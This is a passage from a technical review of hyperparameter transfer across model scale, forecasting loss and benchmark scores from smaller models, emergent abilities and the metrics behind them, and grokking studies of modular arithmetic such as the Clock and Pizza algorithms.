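*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) gives a different explanation. The usual version of weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. Since muP lowers η for hidden weights as the network widens, it also weakens their decay, by a factor of 16 when the width grows from 256 to 4,096. "Independent" weight decay multiplies by 1 − λ instead, so it does not depend on the learning rate. In LLaMA-style models with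 up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well with independent decay and poorly with the usual kind. Models without decay fell in between. Good transfer in a practical run therefore doesn't show that muP's rules alone are responsible.

### Beyond width

Developers change depth, batch size and training duration as well as width when they scale up a model. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) combined rules for these changes in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*. When the batch becomes four times larger, their rules double both the learning rate and the weight decay. When the run becomes four times longer at the same batch size, the best learning rate roughly halves. Their rules also raise the weight decay coefficient λ in proportion to width, which cancels the weakening of weight decay under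 muP.

They used these rules to transfer the results of a much more detailed search. At 50 million parameters, they tuned separate settings for 13 types of component. The best settings shared across components needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. They then moved both sets of settings to a model of about a billion parameters, with 420 times the compute. The detailed settings still trained the model faster, but the speed-up had fallen to 27%. The team does not know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or large models benefit less from detailed tuning. It tested only one dataset and one shape of learning-rate schedule, and the shape may matter. In a separate search over 4,842 schedules, the best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best one for a longer run.

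In mixture-of-experts models, the number and size of the experts can also change with scale. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, extended the transfer rules to cover both. They found that the best learning rate and initial scale held from 51 million to 2 billion total parameters when the fraction of experts active for each token stayed the same. If that fraction falls, each expert processes fewer tokens per batch, and the team did not expect settings to transfer. Their main comparison activated one expert in four, whereas Kimi K3 activates one in 56. It also trained every model on only a billion tokens, or half a token per parameter for the largest, so it is weak evidence about full-length training.

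### Fitting the best settings directly

The Step Law, published in 2025, takes an empirical approach and keeps standard scaling. Its developers fitted the best peak learning rate η* and batch size B* (in tokens) in models with 59 million to 1 billion parameters:

η* = 1.79·N^(−0.713)·D^(0.307) and B* = 0.58·D^(0.571)

Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested the law below that range, using 935 runs on simple children's stories. It recommended learning rates that were too high, typically by a factor of four. Power laws still fitted the best settings, and the best batch size still depended on the amount of data but not on model size. The constants, however, were different:

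η* = 0.0985·N^(−0.508)·D^(0.238) and B* = 0.00036·D^(0.931)

The law therefore carried over in form, but with different constants. For a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the small-scale formula gives a learning rate of 0.00075, not far from the Step Law's 0.0010. But it gives a batch size of 1.4 million tokens, about three times the Step Law's 440,000, so a developer who relied on tiny models would set the batch size far too high.

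Model size may not be the only cause. Romanyukov's team also used different data, a much smaller vocabulary and a different warm-up, and it used one seed throughout. Its fit covered models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, which leaves most of the range below 59 million untested.

### Reproducing the failures of large models

Large training runs sometimes fail with settings that caused no trouble in smaller ones. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced two such failures by training small models at high learning rates. In one, the scores inside attention heads grow too large. In the other, the output logits drift far from the log probabilities they are supposed to represent. The remedies developed for large models are a layer that normalises the vectors behind the attention scores and a penalty on the output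 logits. They worked just as well in the small models, which suggests that the failures have the same causes at both sizes. Mlodozeniec's team built both remedies into its models.

Wortsman's team also showed that researchers can predict some instabilities from how activations and gradients change with model size, if they know which quantity to watch. When Yang and colleagues trained their 6.7-billion-parameter model with settings from the 40-million-parameter one, numerical problems made it diverge repeatedly, and they had to switch the whole run to higher precision.

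## Forecasting task performance from smaller models

A developer with a fitted scaling law and training settings that transfer can forecast the loss of a large run before doing most of the training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss with high accuracy. Marin, an open project that trains language models, has since done the same with its Delphi models. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance used 300 times less compute than training the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, and was within 0.2% of that model's final loss.

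People want models that can do tasks, though, and task performance is harder to forecast. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the same 25-billion-parameter model answered 25.9% correctly. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, extrapolated from the GSM8K scores of much smaller Delphi models and underestimated this score by 13 percentage points. Including models with up to a tenth of the large model's compute in the extrapolation reduced the error by only one point.

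### From loss to a correct answer

Task performance is hard to forecast partly because the training loss is an average over every token in a huge collection of text, while a task depends on a few of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model's loss on the correct answer to a question can differ from that average and can fall at a different rate.

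*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the best wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

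### Emergent abilities

Some scores stay at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise quickly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

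| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

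The last task shows that a flat curve can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a larger Google model with a similar design, later did better than chance without the changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower these thresholds. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B, a later model from Meta, could outperform the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters. The table therefore describes particular models from 2020 to 2022. It remains important because it shows that a small model's failure at a task may be poor evidence about a larger one.

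### Jumps produced by the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a grader marks it right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

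| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but raises the score by only about 11 points, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 removes one more and raises it by 24. A small test makes the change look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model at 0.5 has about a 91% chance of getting none right and so appearing to lack the ability altogether.

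Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparently sudden improvements depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers. The gaps between model sizes also matter. Only four sizes were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so any improvement between those two would look sudden.

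Schaeffer and his colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of its reported emergent abilities. They also deliberately produced jumps in the scores of small image-reconstruction networks by inventing an all-or-nothing metric. They knew of no earlier reports of emergence in such networks. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage of emergence "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

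This explains the arithmetic results well, and it suggests forecasting them by extrapolating the accuracy per token and raising it to the tenth power. But the calculation magnifies errors. If the forecast accuracy per token is 0.90, give or take 0.02, the score could be anywhere from 28% to 43%. The jump in the score is also real to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact-match scoring might hide gradual progress, and had found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores stayed flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation because many classification tasks, which don't require long answers, had jumps too.

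### Thresholds and chance

Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. At the same loss, models of different sizes scored about the same. Scores on eight tasks improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of GSM8K, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

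On the two exams, the threshold remained when Du's team replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which has no cutoff. The team also tried the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in LaMDA, another Google model. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but that doesn't necessarily mean a model knows more. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random averages 1.5. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, the error halves to 0.75, though the model still doesn't know any answers. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weaker evidence against emergence than it seems.

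The threshold of 2.2 is specific to this team's data and tokens. The evidence for it comes from three long runs, because the team's 28 smaller models stayed near chance on all four tasks. Even so, changing the metric did not remove the threshold.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer the different explanation that whether a model acquires an ability depends on luck, and that larger models have better odds. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually.

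Most studies train one model per size. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 63% chance of seeing a jump, a 27% chance of seeing two failures and a 7% chance of seeing two successes. In the remaining 3% of cases, the smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails.

The split remained when Zhao's team scored each answer by the model's highest loss on any one token, so it was not an effect of exact-match scoring. No run succeeded below a minimum size. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

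Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao's team took Qwen2.5 models, randomised their last attention layer and output matrix, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. The smaller model's MMLU losses also fell into two groups, but the distribution of its training losses had a single smooth peak. Runs with similar training losses can therefore differ in whether they can do the task.

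*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies models trained from scratch rather than damaged models being repaired, using the repeated Pythia runs of up to 410 million parameters. Abilities again appeared sharply and at random during training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task needs. Nobody has trained a very large model with enough different seeds to find out whether its abilities vary as much.

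### Predictable tasks are a minority

Some researchers forecast task performance by fitting a simple curve to it as a function of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often this works. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it jumped, rose and fell, was too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or got worse as models improved, which is called inverse scaling.

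Inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models grow, makes forecasting particularly difficult because it can reverse. If performance recovers at larger sizes, extrapolating from the decline predicts a change in the wrong direction. Chance differences between runs can produce a similar pattern. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded as models grew, even though average accuracy among the successful runs kept rising.

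Comparing models trained on different data requires a common validation text, and Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of text can change which training corpus looks better. When models had the same loss on text from C4, a collection of web pages, those trained on the RedPajama corpus did better than those trained on C4 at CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. The C4 models did better when loss on computer code was equal instead. This is likely because the two corpora prepare models differently for code. If models trained on one corpus reach a low loss on code early in training, while they are still weak, matching models by code loss pairs them with stronger models trained on the other corpus.

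The three researchers limit their claim about the 39% figure to current practice. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the earlier study but improved steadily in another set of models, whose setup differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in that second set only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A developer who finds a good curve for one task and setup may therefore have no reason to trust it in another.

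### Equal loss and similar abilities

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They used over 6,000 checkpoints to study how a model's loss on ordinary text relates to its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. A single curve usually described the relationship:

L_task ≈ K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

The two E terms are irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of training at a time. Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect on the curve, and the tokenizer usually had little. Even replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba, which does not use attention, barely changed the curve. Changing the training data shifted it substantially. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens.

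| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on task answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

All four models have nearly the same loss on ordinary text. The two trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, have a much lower loss on MMLU answers, whichever architecture they use.

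The two findings are compatible because they concern different properties of the curve relating loss to ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data share a curve, while Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the curve often has a shape that no simple formula captures. A researcher can therefore expect two models trained on the same data to score about the same at equal loss, even without being able to forecast the score. The reversals on CoQA came from comparing models trained on different data, which gives them different curves. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on the shared curve when they compare transformer designs by loss alone, assuming that equal loss brings equal abilities.

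That assumption has limits. Mayilvahanan's team measured loss on the correct answers, and some of the models it tested never beat chance accuracy. Zhao's experiments suggest that, near a threshold, runs with different seeds can differ in a single ability even if their training loss and average scores across many tasks are similar. Some training methods may also change how accuracy relates to loss. Mayilvahanan's team cites a study in which this relationship was different for models that gained layers during training than for ordinary ones. That is a reason to check task scores as well as loss for designs that grow during training, such as the one Chen's team projected to large scale.

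### Choosing training data

To choose training data, developers often train small models on each candidate dataset and compare their task scores. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this method picks the better dataset. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one with the better small-model scores also produced the better billion-parameter model, judged by its average score across three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

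Comparisons using models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but about 60 comparisons were still wrong. Each of these runs took only about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, since every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

Magnusson's team tried eight scaling-law methods, which extrapolate from several model sizes, and none chose between datasets better than a ranking at one size did for the same compute. Scaling laws should be able to predict when one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at one size cannot do. The measured trends crossed often, but the team could not easily tell real crossings from noise. The standard deviation between random seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets, even at a billion parameters.

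Small models predicted how datasets would rank for a larger target model better on some tasks than on others. They could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the target model, but the ranking on BoolQ was almost unpredictable until the runs were nearly as large as the target. A task works well for this kind of prediction if the differences in score between datasets are large relative to the variation between random seeds.

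The choice of metric also matters. Ranking small models by the probability they gave to correct answers led to decisions that were over 80% accurate on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, with 0.01% of the target's compute. A tiny model may never write a working program, but it can still give a correct program a higher probability than another tiny model does. This method did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, and ranking by accuracy tended to work better once the small runs had more than about a tenth of the target's compute.

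*DataDecide* shows that small runs can usually rank datasets correctly across a modest gap in scale. Its target models had only a billion parameters, and all its models used the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The study provides much less evidence about which data to choose for a model a thousand times larger.

### Forecasts from models that score zero

Performance on a task is hardest to forecast when every model that researchers can afford to train fails at it. To forecast scores on MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, Marin first extrapolates the probability that its Delphi models give to correct answers. This probability improves smoothly even for models trained with fewer than 10^21 operations, whose accuracy is still near chance. Marin then converts the extrapolated probability into accuracy using a curve fitted to other developers' models.

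Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, instead gave small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They assumed that performance stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold, then rises linearly as the loss falls further. They measured how the threshold changes with the amount of extra training data, fitted an "emergence law" to those changes, and extrapolated to almost no extra data. This gave an estimate of the loss at which a model without the extra training will acquire the ability from a few examples in its prompt. The estimate depends on the threshold continuing to change regularly as the amount of extra data approaches zero, where small models provide no direct evidence.

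Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier and leave the model alone. They reveal part of a worked solution, or hide a random share of its words, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without hints, models stayed near zero until about 10^22. The team then fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels:

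accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

Here H is the hint level, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, A and B are the upper and lower limits of the fitted curve, and F is the score of a model that is still guessing. The formula treats larger hints as equivalent to more compute, so small models with large hints show the part of the curve that large models will reach without hints. Setting H to zero gives the forecast.

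Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations and hints from a stronger model, the team predicted the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, which used a thousand times as much compute, to within 3 points. Across several model families and three difficult benchmarks, the simpler kinds of hint helped to cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is the best evidence so far that researchers can forecast an ability from models that almost entirely lack it. But the large models already existed, so the team was predicting results it had set aside rather than unknown ones. Its main comparison also left out cases where every model already scored above zero, which give ordinary extrapolation more usable data.

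Some forecasts extrapolate over shorter distances. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to the task performance of models with up to 17 billion parameters, and used smaller experiments to predict accuracy at up to 6.7 times those experiments' training budget.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to make the forecast instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 144 of the *DataDecide* runs, each tested on 66 tasks. Its inputs are a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, which contain information that the average loss discards. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted later accuracy with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard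 S-shaped curves, even though the curves had the true future loss as an input. The network also ranked competing models correctly 76.6% of the time, and it worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, far larger than those in its training data.

Much of this advantage comes from using the run's earlier results, which the S-shaped curves do not use. A version of the network given only past accuracies, without loss or token probabilities, still beat those curves on nine of ten main benchmarks. The task is also easier than forecasting a larger model from smaller ones, because the developer must complete a fifth of the large model's training run before the network can make its forecast.

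## Delayed generalisation in controlled experiments on small tasks

Abilities that appear suddenly are hard to forecast, and a curve of scores does not show whether the model's internals changed just as suddenly. Researchers can check this in very small networks, and have done so most thoroughly for delayed generalisation, or grokking, in networks that learn to fill in tables of arithmetic.

### Filling in a table

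Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on operations such as addition modulo 97, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Each transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting embeddings. Every number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn about the numbers' order and size only from the equations. The team trained each network on a random share of the equations for an operation and tested it on the rest.

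In the best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It fitted those examples within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved in the first 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. The loss on unseen equations rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, which would normally be a good reason to stop training.

The delay depends heavily on the share of the table used for training. In the task of combining permutations of five objects, when the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make generalisation take five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and unseen equations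 rose more closely together.

Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes the team tried. The million-step run used no weight decay, however, because the team wanted to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The network never generalised on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it only memorised its examples even when trained on 95% of the table.

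### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and began to succeed on unseen pairs after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

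Let P be the modulus and let w = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The embedding represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention heads and the MLP block then combine the coordinates of a and b:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These formulas require multiplication. A head can multiply because its attention weights depend on the inputs, and those weights multiply the information it copies. The last matrices then give each possible answer c the score

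cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b, apart from multiples of P.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn from the next. The coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The first formula gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2. The table shows the score for each possible answer with each of two frequencies alone and with both together.

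| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 1.60 with two, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. The second frequency matters more when the modulus is larger. With modulus 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at k = 35.

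### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The embedding contained substantial amounts of six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network made significant use of five. A weighted sum of five cosine scores, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits.

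Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The team also identified ten directions in the MLP block's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The damage was much more specific than for most of the language-model circuits in Li and Subramani's tests, where removing another task's circuit often did nearly as much damage. Four more networks with different random seeds used the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

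### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, and it measures how well the new algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network could do by memorisation. They used the two measures to divide the run into three phases.

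| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training loss hardly changes, but the network increasingly relies on the rotation algorithm rather than memorised answers. It has learned the algorithm before its accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the lag to noise that spoils the algorithm's answers until weight decay removes the memorised solution causing it.

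The sudden change in accuracy therefore hid a gradual change inside the network. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smoother way of scoring answers can remove some apparent jumps. That would not have worked here, because the loss on unseen pairs is already a smooth measure, and it also stayed high until the cleanup phase. The researchers could see the gradual change only after they understood the network's mechanism.

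The method is hard to use as a warning because the team could calculate either measure only once they knew which frequencies the finished network used. The team also describes a version that checks all 56 frequencies, but it still works only for this task. Neither version predicts when a network will generalise. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they generalised at different times. The analysis also took a lot of manual work on a very small network.

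### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to a network can change the algorithm it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method Clock and compared two networks trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so cannot multiply one input by another.

The network with constant attention averages the two points on the circle instead. The first coordinate of their midpoint is

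½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

The second coordinate has the same form, with a sine in place of the last cosine. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre of the circle whose direction depends only on a + b. The MLP block can work out which line it is from absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU functions. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, it can also double the half-angle and recover the full sum. The resulting score is

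|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The lines divide the circle into slices, so the team called this algorithm the Pizza. Its weakness is the extra factor at the front. In the example with modulus 7 and k = 1, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, although both have the answer 2. The points for 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles. It answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the Clock network answered every pair correctly with three.

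When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, while the Clock formula explained 75%. They then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. The learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock. For some attention strengths, widening the network would therefore change the algorithm it learns, even though accuracy would be perfect at both sizes.

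Many of the networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team did not fully analyse these arrangements. Nanda and colleagues had found a version of the Clock in every network that generalised with weight decay, but they examined only about two dozen networks, none with weakened attention.

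### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. If a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both sets.

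A prime modulus cannot be split up like this, but McCracken and colleagues show that a neuron tuned to one frequency does something similar by responding to an "approximate coset", a group of numbers that are close together when counted in steps of a certain size. Neurons at several frequencies respond to different groups that contain the answer, and adding their outputs identifies it. The argument assumes that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, which their experiments support for MLPs and transformers of one to four layers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that different architectures use different intermediate steps to compute the same function, which maps two angles to one.

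The shared plan implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and MLPs. But someone planning an ablation on a new network would still need to know which version of the plan it uses. Whether the mechanism carries over therefore depends on how detailed the description of it is.

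Researchers have had similar disputes about other operations. Combining two permutations is like multiplying two matrices, and rotations are a simple case of this. One team therefore proposed that networks learn matrix versions of the rotation method for many kinds of operation. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team studied networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

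*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies stand out in networks trained on modular multiplication when the analysis uses a Fourier transform suited to multiplication. Earlier studies found that these networks used all frequencies, which suggested a much messier algorithm, because they applied a transform suited to addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) also found that different measures tracked progress on multiplication than on addition.

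The network turns multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms, the powers to which a fixed number must be raised to give other numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, or 6, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that, for a network given only abstract symbols, multiplication modulo a prime p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1.

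The rotation method also appears outside transformers that read symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found delayed generalisation and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. The delay is less robust than the algorithm, and in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) it weakened as the number of inputs to the sum rose from two to five.

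### Explaining the delay

Nanda and colleagues offer an explanation for the delay, which they describe as speculative. A network that memorises needs larger or more numerous weights as its training set grows, while the weights needed for the rotation algorithm don't grow with the number of examples. With enough data, weight decay therefore favours the algorithm, but memorisation is easier to reach at first. This fits their results from varying the share of pairs used for training. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it generalised late, and with 60% or more it generalised at once.

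In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) give a more general explanation based on the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights. Training loss is high when the weight norm is small and low everywhere else, but loss on unseen data is low only in a middle range. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training examples quickly but generalise late, because its weights take a long time to shrink into that range. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce delayed generalisation on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. This is evidence that the delay depends at least partly on the training setup rather than on arithmetic.

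Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the idea into a formula. Once a network fits its training examples, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so weight decay does most of the work. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so the weights shrink exponentially and the delay should be proportional to

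(1/ηλ) · ln(V_mem/V_post)

where V_mem is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorised its examples and V_post is the same sum after it generalises. Doubling the learning rate or the weight decay should halve the delay if the two sums stay the same. The table shows the results for addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average steps to 99% accuracy on unseen pairs |
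|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

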